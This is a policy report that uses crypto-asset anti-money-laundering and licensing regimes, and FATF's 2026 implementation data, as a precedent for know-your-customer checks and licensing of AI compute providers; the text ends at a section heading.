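# Crypto-asset regulation as a precedent for licensing and tracing purchases of AI computing power

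## Background: customer checks, crypto exchanges and rented AI chips

Crypto-asset regulation governs businesses that deal in digital tokens such as bitcoin. Much of it consists of anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, which lawmakers first wrote for banks. These rules require financial firms to identify their customers, monitor their transactions and report suspicious activity to the authorities. In October 2018 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets AML standards and assesses countries against them, extended those standards to crypto exchanges. Governments have spent the eight years since then turning them into national law.

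Some researchers and companies want similar rules for compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Developers of large models often rent compute from cloud companies. Under the proposals, a cloud company would run a know-your-customer (KYC) check on anyone renting enough to train such a model, establishing who the customer is, who controls it and whether its activity fits its stated purpose. The proposals draw directly on banking rules. Crypto is the more recent test of whether governments can extend those rules to a new industry that sells across borders.

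### How a crypto transfer works

A crypto-asset is a transferable digital token on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold copies of and update together. The owner controls the token with a pair of cryptographic keys. The public key yields an address, which works much like an account number, and the private key is a secret that produces digital signatures. To pay someone, the owner signs an instruction to move tokens from one address to another with the private key and broadcasts it to the network. The network's computers check that the signature matches the sending address and that the address holds enough tokens, then add the transfer to the ledger. No bank takes part, and in practice nobody can reverse the transfer.

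A ledger entry contains addresses, an amount and a time, but no names. Crypto is pseudonymous rather than anonymous, because an address works like a pen name and anyone can read the whole ledger on most blockchains. Once an investigator connects an address with a person, perhaps because the person gave it to an online shop along with a delivery address, the investigator can link every payment from that crypto address to the same person. Mixers make this harder by pooling many people's tokens before paying them out again, and a few kinds of token hide the details of transfers altogether. According to FATF's *Updated Guidance for a Risk-Based Approach to Virtual Assets* (2021), public ledgers can help investigators, especially in combination with other information, as long as no such tools are used.

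Much of that other information comes from exchanges, the businesses where customers swap tokens for bank money. A thief who wants to buy a house with stolen bitcoin will probably need an exchange. FATF describes exchanges as on and off ramps to the regulated financial system, and its first guidance on the subject, in 2015, concentrated on them. It also had a legal reason to start there, since AML standards mostly place duties on intermediaries rather than individuals. When two people transfer tokens directly between self-hosted wallets, whose owners hold the keys themselves, no intermediary is involved, so nobody has a duty to run checks. FATF conceded in 2021 that its standards could lose their effect if enough criminal activity moved to such transfers and never passed through an exchange.

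The FATF standards cover exchanges and other crypto service providers, including businesses that transfer or safeguard tokens for customers or provide financial services related to the sale of new ones. They exclude firms that only supply internet or cloud services to the industry. Hosting an exchange therefore doesn't give a cloud company AML duties, and customer checks for compute would need a separate legal basis.

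### What happens when a customer opens an account

An anti-money-laundering (AML) regime for crypto has four parts: licensing, identity checks, monitoring and reporting. Suppose Ana, a shop owner, wants to buy some bitcoin.

Before Ana becomes a customer, her exchange must hold a licence or registration at least in the country where it was created. A public authority there must have the power to inspect the exchange, demand information and impose penalties.

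When Ana applies, the exchange checks her identity. It typically takes her name, address, date of birth and a national identity or passport number, verifies them against independent documents or data, and asks what she wants the account for. Some exchanges also log her internet address and device. If she applied on behalf of a company, the exchange would have to find the company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. (For a customer in a corporate group, the corresponding question is which company is the ultimate parent, at the top of the ownership chain.) An exchange that cannot complete the check must turn Ana away and consider reporting her.

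Monitoring starts once the account is open. Ana said she wanted to save a little of her income each month, and deposits of a few hundred euros a month fit that. If €200,000 arrives from a dozen unfamiliar addresses and leaves within the hour, the exchange's software should flag it and a human analyst should review it. The analyst can tell this is odd only by comparing it with what Ana said about herself at the start, so weak identity checks also weaken monitoring.

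If the analyst finds the transfers suspicious, the exchange sends a report to the national financial intelligence unit, which collects such reports. FATF wants a report for any amount, even if the transaction didn't go through.

Exchanges must also follow the Travel Rule. When Ana sends tokens to a customer of another crypto service provider, her exchange must send that provider identifying details of both sender and recipient at the same time. The receiving provider can then screen the names against sanctions lists, freeze the tokens if necessary and keep a record for investigators. FATF adapted the rule from its standard for bank wires. Regulation Tomorrow reports that FATF revised that standard in June 2025, with effect by the end of 2030.

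### How AI developers obtain compute

To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers a little after each batch. The unit for this work is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as one multiplication. FLOP measure the total quantity of work, while US export-control law measures a chip's speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

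Anyone who wants to train a large AI model within months needs thousands of chips at once. For illustration, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or nearly 800 years, on one chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. On 10,000 of these chips, it would take about 29 days. Both inputs are round numbers, and the actual time depends on the speed of the chips and the size of the model.

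The chips also have to sit close together, because they share the work and constantly exchange results over very fast connections. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) says that thousands to tens of thousands of chips are usually housed in one place. An early example is the supercomputer in Iowa on which OpenAI developed GPT-4. Microsoft's white paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023) says it had more than 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip.

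A developer can get such a cluster in several ways. It can buy the chips and build its own data centre, as Meta has done, in which case no seller of compute is involved. It can lease a whole facility that another company builds for it. The Iowa machine, which Microsoft built for OpenAI's exclusive use, was roughly this kind of arrangement. It can rent chips by the hour from a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which avoids the upfront cost. Or it can rent a larger provider's capacity through a reseller, in which case the owner of the chips knows the reseller but may know nothing about the developer. "Compute provider" covers every business that rents out access to AI chips, including resellers.

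These categories overlap. Google is both a cloud company and a developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules by labelling its own use as internal, but a KYC check is poorly suited to this case because the seller and the customer are the same firm.

### Where the proposal came from

An executive order of January 2021 directed the US Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify who was opening accounts. The order was aimed at hackers, not AI training. Proposals to use such checks for AI followed in 2023. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues asked the British government to make compute providers adopt know-your-customer (KYC) processes and AI companies report their largest training runs. In May of that year, Microsoft cited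 banking's KYC principle and suggested that data-centre operators might report any use of compute that looked like a large training run.

That October, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) set out the detailed design. It proposed that the US government set a threshold in FLOP, high enough that only developers of frontier models would reach it. Providers would identify every customer at or above the threshold, along with its beneficial owners, and report any of these customers that matched a high-risk profile. Providers would not need to inspect customers' code or data, because they already record each customer's chip-hours for billing.

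Egan and Heim expected the burden to be light, because purchases on this scale run to tens of millions of dollars and customers usually negotiate them with a sales team well in advance. The illustrative run above, for example, comes to about 7 million chip-hours, or $21 million at an assumed price of $3 an hour. The argument is strong for one customer placing one big order, but weaker if the customer divides the order among several providers or shell companies. US banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by splitting their money into smaller sums, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim thought developers might try the same with training runs.

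In March 2024 Heim and colleagues broadened the idea by describing compute providers as regulatory intermediaries, private businesses that do part of a regulator's work because they stand between the state and the people it wants to oversee. Airlines do this when they check passengers' identities and refuse boarding, and telephone companies do it when they keep records of their customers' activities. In their account, a compute provider can protect its customers' models from theft, keep records, verify what customers report and cut off those who break the rules. Regulators would also have far fewer firms to supervise than they do in banking.

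By then the US government had begun to act. A second executive order, in October 2023, called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those training powerful models. In April 2024, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) discussed the Commerce Department's draft rules, which the department was due to finish within the year. It did not, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

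Both papers propose untested designs, based on what providers' billing systems record and on the history of banking, where the rules had decades to settle. Crypto can provide some of the missing practical evidence, because regulators had to apply bank rules to crypto firms that had grown up without them. This has not been easy, and FATF (2026) found only modest improvement from year to year in how countries apply its crypto standards.

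### Four aims

People who favour customer checks for compute want them for different reasons, and a scheme that serves one purpose may be useless for another.

One aim is to enforce export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, under rules run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A Chinese company that cannot buy the chips may still be able to rent them in another country. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* points out that rental gives the regulator an advantage, because a provider can meter a customer's use and shut it off at any stage, whereas nobody can call back a chip after shipping it. BIS addressed rental in its 2026 remote access rule, an interim final rule of 19 November on data centres that supply compute to companies headquartered in China and certain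 other countries. For this purpose the seller mainly needs to know where the customer's ultimate parent is, and a purely domestic customer matters little.

Another aim is to know who is training frontier models, so that the government can talk to them about risks and is not taken by surprise. Domestic customers matter most for this purpose, because many of the leading developers are American. The seller has to add up each customer's total compute and report it to the government, but does not have to refuse anyone. The government will not see developers that own their chips unless those developers report their own use.

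Detecting misuse is harder to fit into the same scheme. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some models that raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, or that help with targeted cyberattacks, need little compute to train. A threshold set for frontier models would miss them. Much misuse also involves no training, only access to a finished model, and the AI company is then better placed than the cloud company to notice it. For this reason, BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, treats checks by AI companies on their users as a separate proposal.

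The most ambitious aim is to license developers, so that nobody may train a model above a certain size without permission. Microsoft endorsed licensing both developers and data-centre operators in 2023. In the version that Heim and colleagues sketch, the compute provider would act as a gatekeeper, withholding compute until the developer proved that it had notified the government or obtained approval. Crypto offers little guidance here, because the AML standards require exchanges, but not their customers, to be licensed or registered.

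## How crypto-asset rules vary by region and how far they are in force

FATF has no power to make law, so each government decides which crypto firms need a licence, which authority issues it and how to treat foreign firms with local customers. Some governments vet exchanges almost as closely as banks, others ask for little more than a registration form, and a growing number ban the business outright. A country that wanted to license compute providers would face similar choices, and experience with crypto rules gives some idea of how long it takes to put them into practice.

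### The European Union

Until recently, crypto exchanges in the EU registered under the anti-money-laundering (AML) laws of individual member states. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1114* (2023), usually called the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation or MiCA, replaced this with one licence for the whole Union. MiCA sets rules on a firm's capital, its management and its handling of customers' tokens, while separate EU laws contain most of the AML duties.

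The regulation bars anyone from providing crypto services in the EU without authorisation, according to *Article 59 Authorisation*, published by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). A specialist crypto firm needs a registered office in a member state to be authorised. Banks and certain other licensed financial companies can use a shorter procedure.

A firm applies to the authority in the country of its registered office. It sends documents including a business plan, proof of its capital, evidence that its managers are fit for the job and a description of its anti-money-laundering controls. Under ESMA's *Article 63 Assessment of the application for authorisation*, the authority must acknowledge the application within five working days. It has 25 working days from receipt to check that nothing is missing, and another 40 from the date the file is complete to decide. An application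 that is complete when submitted should therefore take about three months, but in practice the process can take much longer if documents are missing.

A licensed firm doesn't need to apply again to serve customers in other member states. ESMA's *Article 65 Cross-border provision of crypto-asset services* requires the firm only to send some information to its home authority, which forwards it to the other countries. The firm can start there within about two weeks.

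This arrangement makes every country depend on the quality of the others' licensing offices. EU lawmakers left licensing to national authorities because the industry was still fairly small, according to a recital to the regulation reproduced by Springlex. In July 2025 an ESMA review found that Malta's authority had adequate staff and expertise but had licensed one crypto firm while some important issues were still open. That December the European Commission proposed moving the supervision of crypto service providers to ESMA. If several countries agreed to recognise each other's compute licences, providers would have the same incentive to apply wherever the checks were lightest.

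The EU's MiCA licensing rules took effect on 30 December 2024, but Funds Europe, quoting ESMA, explains that member states could let existing firms continue under national law for up to 18 months more, until 1 July 2026. Euronews' *New EU crypto rules could force hundreds of firms to exit* (2026) reported that fewer than one in five of more than 1,200 registered firms, or roughly 240, had a licence by May, two months before the deadline. Regulators may have rejected some of the others, but firms could also have been waiting for a decision, or have merged, closed or never applied.

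ESMA's *Statement on the end of transitional periods under MiCA* (April 2026) told firms without a licence to carry out their wind-down plans by 1 July. In June, ESMA acknowledged that some large providers might miss the deadline. It required them to stop taking new EU customers at once, limit their services to helping existing customers sell or move their tokens, and continue customer checks and monitoring until the wind-down was complete. Any licensed firm that took over their customers had to run its own checks on them.

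*Europa moderniza su registro cripto* (iProUP, 1 December 2026) reports that some of the largest crypto firms, including Bitget and Binance, the world's largest exchange, were still missing from the EU's list of licensed firms five months after the licensing deadline. A firm missing from the list has no licence, but it may still have customers in the EU. ESMA keeps the list in spreadsheets and plans to replace them with a digital platform in 2027.

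Under MiCA, a foreign firm may serve an EU customer without a licence only if the customer approaches it entirely on its own initiative. According to ESMA's text of Article 61, a firm that advertises in the EU cannot avoid this rule by having customers sign a statement that they came unprompted. A firm that a customer has genuinely approached also may not market new kinds of services to that customer. A similar rule for compute would let a government regulate foreign providers that market to its companies, but a developer looking for a discreet supplier could avoid the rule by contacting a foreign provider first.

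### The United States

The United States started regulating crypto earlier and has never had a single crypto licence. Since 2013 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) has treated exchanges as money transmitters, the legal category for companies that send money on behalf of others. They must register with FinCEN as money services businesses, run an anti-money-laundering (AML) programme and report suspicious activity. Firms register by filing a form, and FinCEN doesn't approve them or examine their managers or finances before they open. An exchange based abroad must also register if it does a substantial part of its business in the United States, even without an office there.

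States do the closer vetting. Most license money transmitters, though they differ on when crypto activity counts as money transmission. New York has had a separate crypto licence, the BitLicense, since 2015. The state's financial regulator reviews an applicant's capital, security and AML controls before the firm may serve New Yorkers. An exchange that wants customers across the country may have to satisfy dozens of state regulators, while a European competitor has to satisfy only one.

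Congress has begun to add federal rules. In July 2025 it passed the GENIUS Act, which covers stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Only approved issuers may offer stablecoins in the United States, and these issuers must follow anti-money-laundering rules. The act takes effect in January 2027 at the latest. In the same month that Congress passed it, the House of Representatives passed a broader bill, the CLARITY Act, and sent it to the Senate. That bill would divide supervision of other tokens, and of the exchanges that trade them, between the federal securities and commodities regulators.

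Rules on compute would probably not be split up in this way, because export controls are federal. FinCEN's experience is still relevant. BIS would learn from a registration form which companies rent out AI chips, but not whether any of them can identify a shell company.

### Other large markets

Japan was the first large economy to write a law specifically for crypto exchanges. It did so after the 2014 collapse of Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that was then the world's biggest. Since April 2017, exchanges have had to register with Japan's Financial Services Agency, which vets them first.

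Singapore brought crypto firms under its payments law in 2020. It later found that firms based there could avoid needing a licence by serving only foreign customers, while still benefiting from the country's good reputation. Since June 2025 these firms have needed a licence too, and the regulator has said it will rarely grant one. A country that hosts many data centres could have the same problem if its compute rules covered only sales to domestic customers.

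The United Kingdom has required exchanges to register for anti-money-laundering purposes since 2020, and a fuller licensing regime is due to start in October 2027. Hong Kong has licensed trading platforms under a dedicated law since June 2023. In the United Arab Emirates, the rules depend on location, because Dubai, the financial free zones and the federal government have separate regulators.

| Regime | Who needs a licence or registration | From whom | Are foreign firms caught? | FATF rating |
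|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Exchanges, custodians and other crypto service providers | Authority in the home member state; valid across the EU | Yes, unless the customer makes the approach | Varies: in 2025, Belgium non-compliant, Netherlands largely compliant |
| United States | Firms that exchange or transmit crypto for customers | FinCEN, plus most states | Yes, if a substantial part of their business is there | Largely compliant (2020) |
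| United Kingdom | Exchanges and custodians with a business in the UK | Financial Conduct Authority | Partly; their advertising to UK customers is covered | Largely compliant (2022) |
| Hong Kong | Trading platforms | Securities and Futures Commission | Yes, if they actively market to the public there | Partially compliant (2023) |
| Singapore | Firms that trade, transfer or hold tokens for customers | Monetary Authority of Singapore | Yes, if they solicit customers there | Largely compliant (2026) |
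| Japan | Exchanges and custodians | Financial Services Agency | Yes, if they solicit customers there | Largely compliant (2024) |
| UAE | Most crypto service providers | Separate regulators for Dubai, the free zones and the rest | Generally yes, with differences between zones | Partially compliant (2021) |

Several of the ratings are old and may be out of date. The one for the United Arab Emirates dates from a year before Dubai set up its crypto regulator.

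In a FATF survey, 114 jurisdictions reported which firms their licensing rules cover. In 50 of them, the rules cover only firms created in or run from the jurisdiction. In another 43, the rules cover firms based elsewhere that meet a local test, such as advertising to residents, whether or not they also cover local firms. The other 21 gave a different answer. FATF's minimum standard requires jurisdictions to cover only firms created in or run from their territory.

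### What FATF found in 2026

FATF's July 2026 update is the best available measure of how far crypto-asset rules are in force. It combines a survey with formal assessments, and the two have different weaknesses.

For the survey, FATF asked 205 jurisdictions between February and June 2026 what they had done to regulate crypto-assets, and 147 replied. FATF did not verify their answers. Later questions depended on earlier answers, so a government that had not yet decided how to treat crypto, for example, was not asked about the Travel Rule. FATF assumes that the 58 jurisdictions that didn't reply have made no progress.

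In the assessments, outside evaluators compare a country's rules with FATF's standard and give one of four grades, from compliant to non-compliant. FATF had 149 of these assessments by April 2026. They are more reliable than the survey but often out of date. The grades measure "technical compliance", which means the laws and the powers of the authorities, so a country can get a good grade without having caught anyone breaking the rules.

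Even the written rules in most countries fall short of FATF's standard. FATF rated 51 of the 149 jurisdictions (34%) largely compliant, 64 partially compliant and 33 non-compliant. Of the 51, 23 are FATF members, another 15 belong to its European sister body, and only 13 belong to neither group.

FATF rates only the Bahamas as fully compliant. The country received that rating in 2022, the year FTX, a giant exchange based there, collapsed and was found to have misused billions of dollars of its customers' money. FATF grades anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, not protection against fraud by the exchange itself. The rating therefore wasn't wrong, but a good grade can reveal little about the firms under supervision.

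The figures have improved since 2022, though slowly.

| Year | Fully or largely compliant | Have passed Travel Rule law | Have licensed or registered a firm | Ban crypto firms fully or partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 of 53 (23%) | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 25 of 98 (26%) | 35 of 90 (39%) | – | 16 of 151 (11%) |
| 2024 | 33 of 130 (25%) | 65 of 94 (69%) | 69 of 94 (73%) | 20 of 147 (14%) |
| 2025 | 41 of 138 (30%) | 85 of 117 (73%) | 76 of 117 (65%) | 33 of 163 (20%) |
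| 2026 | 52 of 149 (35%) | 91 of 109 (83%) | 76 of 130 (58%) | 33 of 144 (23%) |

The share of jurisdictions with a good rating hardly changed until 2024 and has since grown by about five percentage points a year. If that continued, half would have a good rating in 2029, eleven years after FATF changed its standards. Part of the change may be due to FATF adding newly assessed countries to the group every year.

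Licensing has stalled rather than gone backwards. The number of survey respondents that had issued a licence rose from 69 in 2024 to 76, and was still 76 in 2026. Their share fell from 73% to 58% over the same period because the survey took in more countries with no licensing system. The number of respondents with neither a licensing law nor one in preparation rose from four in 2025 to 18 in 2026.

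The 83% figure for the Travel Rule, by contrast, is some way above the true worldwide share, because it leaves out countries that ban crypto firms, are undecided or didn't answer. The same 91 jurisdictions make up 44% of all 205, but that figure is too low, since a country with a complete ban has no use for a Travel Rule.

### Laws without practice

In the 2026 survey, 95 of 130 jurisdictions (73%) said they required crypto firms to have a licence or registration. Of these, 76 had licensed or registered at least one firm, and the other 19 had not. This can happen because the market is very small or the law is only a few months old. But FATF also notes that several countries lack a working licensing system, and that many struggle to find out who is running a crypto business.

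The evaluators gave lower ratings than the governments gave themselves, and were satisfied with the licensing rules of only 59 of 149 jurisdictions (40%). The difference is larger for risk assessments, in which a government works out how criminals might use crypto in its country and plans its supervision accordingly. In the survey, 124 of 145 governments (86%) said they had done one, but the evaluators found that only 48 of 149 jurisdictions (32%) met or mostly met the requirement. This is partly due to the age of the assessments. It is also because governments only had to say in the survey whether a risk assessment existed, while the evaluators also looked at whether the government had acted on it.

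Of the 95 surveyed jurisdictions with a licensing requirement, 77 said they had inspected crypto firms, but only 76 had ever licensed one. FATF noticed this discrepancy and warned that some of the responses were confusing. Of the same 95, 67 reported taking enforcement or other administrative action against a firm, slightly fewer than the 70 of 96 a year earlier.

The gap between passing rules and enforcing them is clearest for the Travel Rule. Of the 91 jurisdictions that had passed the law, 55 had never issued a finding or directive on it, or taken any other supervisory or enforcement action. That is 60%, though the report's summary describes it as almost half. FATF attributes this partly to many of the laws being new and to supervisors still talking to firms or having cases in progress, but it also acknowledges that the rule is hard to supervise. In assessments, evaluators were satisfied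 with preventive measures, which include the Travel Rule, in 43 of 149 jurisdictions, the lowest result for any part of the crypto standard.

Counting all countries equally understates how much of the crypto industry is regulated. FATF publishes a separate table for 69 jurisdictions, made up of its members and others with large crypto markets, which together account for about 97% of the global market. Of these, 58 have a licensing law, and 53 of the 58 say they have taken action against at least one firm. The United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong, Singapore, Japan and the United Arab Emirates all answered yes to every question about licensing, inspection, enforcement and the Travel Rule. These answers are self-reported, and a single warning letter would count as action.

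For compute, this group is the better comparison, because most countries have no large AI data centres to supervise. But a small market can do great damage if it specialises in customers that other markets turn away. FATF describes a financial conglomerate in Cambodia that laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025 for fraud gangs and North Korean hackers. Cambodia has a licensing law and a partial ban on crypto, but no Travel Rule.

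### The spread of bans

A government that can't supervise crypto firms may prefer to ban them, which FATF's standards allow. The number of survey respondents with a complete ban rose from 14 in 2024 to 17 in 2025 and 21 in 2026. China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Bangladesh are among them. Partial bans, which often forbid payments in crypto but allow people to invest in it, rose from 6 to 16 and then fell to 12. Complete and partial bans together totalled 33 in both 2025 and 2026, and their share of respondents rose in 2026 because, again, fewer jurisdictions responded.

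A ban is easy to pass but takes work to enforce, because there are no licensed exchanges to tell the authorities about their customers, and the police have to find the illegal exchanges themselves. The 2026 report is inconsistent about whether enforcement is improving. Its summary describes no progress in acting against illegal firms, but its detailed figures show that 16 of the 21 countries with complete bans had acted against them, up from 9 of 17 the year before. Six of the 33 countries with full or partial bans are rated largely compliant.

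The same trade-off exists for compute. If a government bans sales to a group of customers, licensed providers will turn them away, and the government will learn little about where they go instead.

### How long readiness takes

Being ready to regulate an industry can mean having a law, an office that can process applications, or inspectors who visit firms afterwards. It can also mean having punished someone, or being able to get information from a regulator abroad, which matters when a firm and its customers are in different countries. The table gives the latest count for each of these and the time since FATF's change of October 2018. The times are upper limits because a survey shows only that countries had reached a stage by the date they answered.

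| Stage | Position in 2026 | Time after October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Law requiring a licence | 95 of 130 jurisdictions | Under 6 years for most respondents (82 of 94 by 2024) |
| Working licensing office | 76 of 130 have issued a licence | Under 6 years for most respondents (69 of 94 by 2024) |
| Inspections | 77 of the 95 with a licensing law | Under 7 years for most of them (70 of 96 by 2025) |
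| Penalties or other action against a firm | 67 of the 95 with a licensing law | Under 7 years for most of them (70 of 96 by 2025) |
| Action on the Travel Rule | 36 of the 91 with a Travel Rule law | Still a minority after about 7½ years |
| Cooperation abroad | 87 of 149 meet or mostly meet the standard | About 7½ years |

Countries score best on the part of the crypto standard that covers international cooperation, perhaps because many could extend arrangements that their police and financial regulators already had. But the score again covers legal powers, and FATF still lists limited international cooperation among the persistent problems.

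The EU took about as long as the table suggests. It adopted MiCA four years and seven months after FATF's change. The licensing rules began to apply after six years and two months, and the last transitional periods ended after seven years and nine months. FATF's standard wasn't the only reason for the law, and the EU had required exchanges to register since 2020.

Countries have also been slow to put crypto rules other than AML into force. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors threats to the financial system, has issued crypto recommendations that address stability rather than crime. Its October 2025 review of them found significant gaps and inconsistencies between countries.

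A single government can move much faster. Japan passed its exchange law in May 2016 and put it into force eleven months later. The Financial Services Agency registered the first exchanges in September 2017 and was penalising firms by early 2018, less than two years after the law passed. This all happened before FATF changed its standards. Japan already had a capable financial regulator and only a few dozen exchanges to supervise, and a recent disaster had made regulation more urgent.

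In January 2018 thieves stole about $530 million in tokens from the exchange Coincheck while Japan's financial regulator was still considering its application for registration. A transitional rule allowed Coincheck to operate in the meantime, as one did for the European firms that stayed open until July 2026. A compute law would need a similar rule, because a government could hardly order every cloud company to switch off its chips while it processed their applications. During that period the largest providers could be serving their biggest customers before anyone had inspected their checks.

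## How crypto markets differ from cloud markets

Japan could register its crypto exchanges quickly in part because it had only a few dozen. Supporters of customer checks for compute expect a similar advantage worldwide, since a handful of companies own most AI chips and few developers can afford to rent them by the thousand. The 2026 figures only partly support this. Customer checks also depend on what buyers can do with their purchase and what records the sale leaves, and the two markets differ at least as much in these respects as in size.

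### Sellers

Nobody has a reliable count of the world's crypto service providers. The EU alone had more than 1,200 registered firms before its transitional periods ended. An exchange needs staff and servers, but it can put them almost anywhere and move them when the rules change. In decentralised finance (DeFi), software on a blockchain swaps tokens automatically, and it can be hard to tell who controls it. In FATF's 2026 survey, 132 of 142 jurisdictions had not identified any DeFi service in their territory that FATF's standards cover, and only two had licensed or registered one.

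Sellers of compute are much easier to find than sellers of crypto-assets. A data centre with tens of thousands of AI chips is a large building with an enormous electricity supply, and its owner can't move it abroad to escape a regulator. The cloud industry is also concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports estimates by the market-research firm Synergy Research Group that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, and that about 61% of it went to Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

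| Company | Share of cloud spending, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 | Develops large AI models itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% | Yes |
| Google | 13% | 16% | Yes |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% | No |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% | Yes |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | – | 3% | Yes |
| Anthropic | – | 2% | Yes |
| CoreWeave | – | 2% | No |

These shares cover all cloud infrastructure, including storage and ordinary web hosting, so they are a poor guide to who rents out AI chips. Anthropic is on the list even though it rents nearly all of its compute from other companies. Its 2% presumably comes from selling access to Claude models.

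Chip ownership is a closer measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The group measures compute in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, so that it can add up different kinds of chip. Google, the largest owner, holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of Google's total comes from chips it designed itself.

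However, companies don't necessarily rent out the chips they own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Meta has no cloud business, and that Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers in proportions that outsiders don't know. The estimates also leave out smuggled chips and assign a significant minority of the total to unnamed owners. Neither the spending figures nor the ownership figures show who controls the AI chips available for rent, which is what a regulator would most like to know.

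*ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a rating of specialist AI clouds and their larger competitors, is the best evidence on how concentrated the AI cloud market is. It tracks 209 companies that rent out AI chips and rates 84 of them. It puts those 84 at 95% of the market by volume, which would leave about 5% for the other 125. Licensing 84 companies looks manageable, given that EU authorities had licensed roughly 240 crypto firms by May 2026.

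### Buyers

Binance reported in June 2024 that it had 200 million registered users. An exchange of that size has to automate its identity checks, and its analysts look only at the accounts the software flags.

The largest users of AI compute are few, and a seller negotiating a multibillion-dollar contract with one of them already knows who its customer is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Gibson (2026), in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure*, reports that Anthropic has promised about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, two specialist clouds.

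Many organizations besides these five could pay for a large training run. The illustrative run of 10^25 FLOP described earlier needs 10,000 chips for about a month and costs around $21 million. If the chips were H100s, they would amount to 0.6% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Thousands of companies, many governments and some universities could afford $21 million. A good number of big corporations could afford even a run ten times as large, at $210 million. The pool of potential buyers is small only if the regulator is interested in just the very largest runs.

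Not every large customer is a frontier developer. Most AI compute probably goes to other users, according to Epoch AI, although the leading laboratories' share may grow a lot within a few years. A cloud company that checked all its big AI customers would spend much of its time on businesses with no plans to train a frontier model.

Each check would also take longer than a typical check at an exchange. Ana could prove her identity with a passport, but a company may have subsidiaries in several countries and an owner who wants to remain anonymous, so software that compares a face with a passport photo would help little.

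### Tokens, compute, chips and models

After Ana buys her bitcoin, she can move it to a self-hosted wallet and send it from there to anyone without involving the exchange again. Of the 66 jurisdictions that gave FATF a risk rating for such direct transfers, 58 rated them high-risk. Only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collect figures on how common these transfers are, and FATF could not publish a definitive estimate because the data it got from different companies disagreed too much.

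Rented compute is more like electricity than like a crypto token. The customer gets the use of certain chips for certain hours, and unused hours can't be saved for later. The customer can let someone else work through its account, but the work still runs on the provider's chips, where the provider can measure and stop it. Crypto regulators had to deal with years' worth of tokens already held by unknown owners. Rented compute has no such backlog, so a new rule could cover every rented chip-hour from the day it took effect.

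Heim and Egan (2023) point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that export controls let a government control the first sale of a physical chip, but not its later transfers or use. Buyers can also collect chips in small lots and combine them into a cluster. A second-hand chip is in some ways harder to trace than a bitcoin, because no public ledger records its movements.

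A trained model is harder still to control. It is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy it. A model with a trillion numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Once the customer has downloaded the file, closing their cloud account does not affect the model.

| | What the buyer can do with it later | What the seller knows after the sale | Who can stop its use |
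|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Keep it for years or send it to anyone | Only what appears on the public ledger | Usually nobody, though some stablecoin issuers can freeze theirs |
| Rented compute | Nothing, once the hour has passed | How many chips the customer used and for how long | The provider, at any time |
| Chip | Resell it or combine it with others | Usually nothing | Usually nobody |
| Trained model | Copy it without limit | Nothing, once the customer has downloaded it | Nobody, though running it for many users takes a lot of chips |

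Timing therefore matters much more for compute than for crypto. An exchange that learns after a month that a customer is a thief can freeze whatever is left in the account, and investigators may catch the rest when it reaches another exchange. If a cloud company takes a month to learn that its customer was a front for a banned developer, the 10^25 FLOP training run is over. The company can tell the government who trained the model, but it can't get the model back. A check on compute has to work before or during the run.

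The developer may still need a provider after training the model, because running it for the public takes a great deal of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute for this in 2025 and the other half for research and training. A government could therefore make it difficult to offer a forbidden model to millions of people. It would have much less control over a small group that wanted the model for its own use, because the group might need only a few chips.

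Some issuers can freeze their tokens, and one case suggests how customers react. The Cambodian conglomerate described earlier kept some of its money in another company's stablecoin, and the issuer froze more than $29 million of it. According to FATF, the conglomerate then launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze. Similarly, an AI developer worried about losing its rented compute could buy chips instead, if someone was willing to sell them.

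### Public ledgers and private bills

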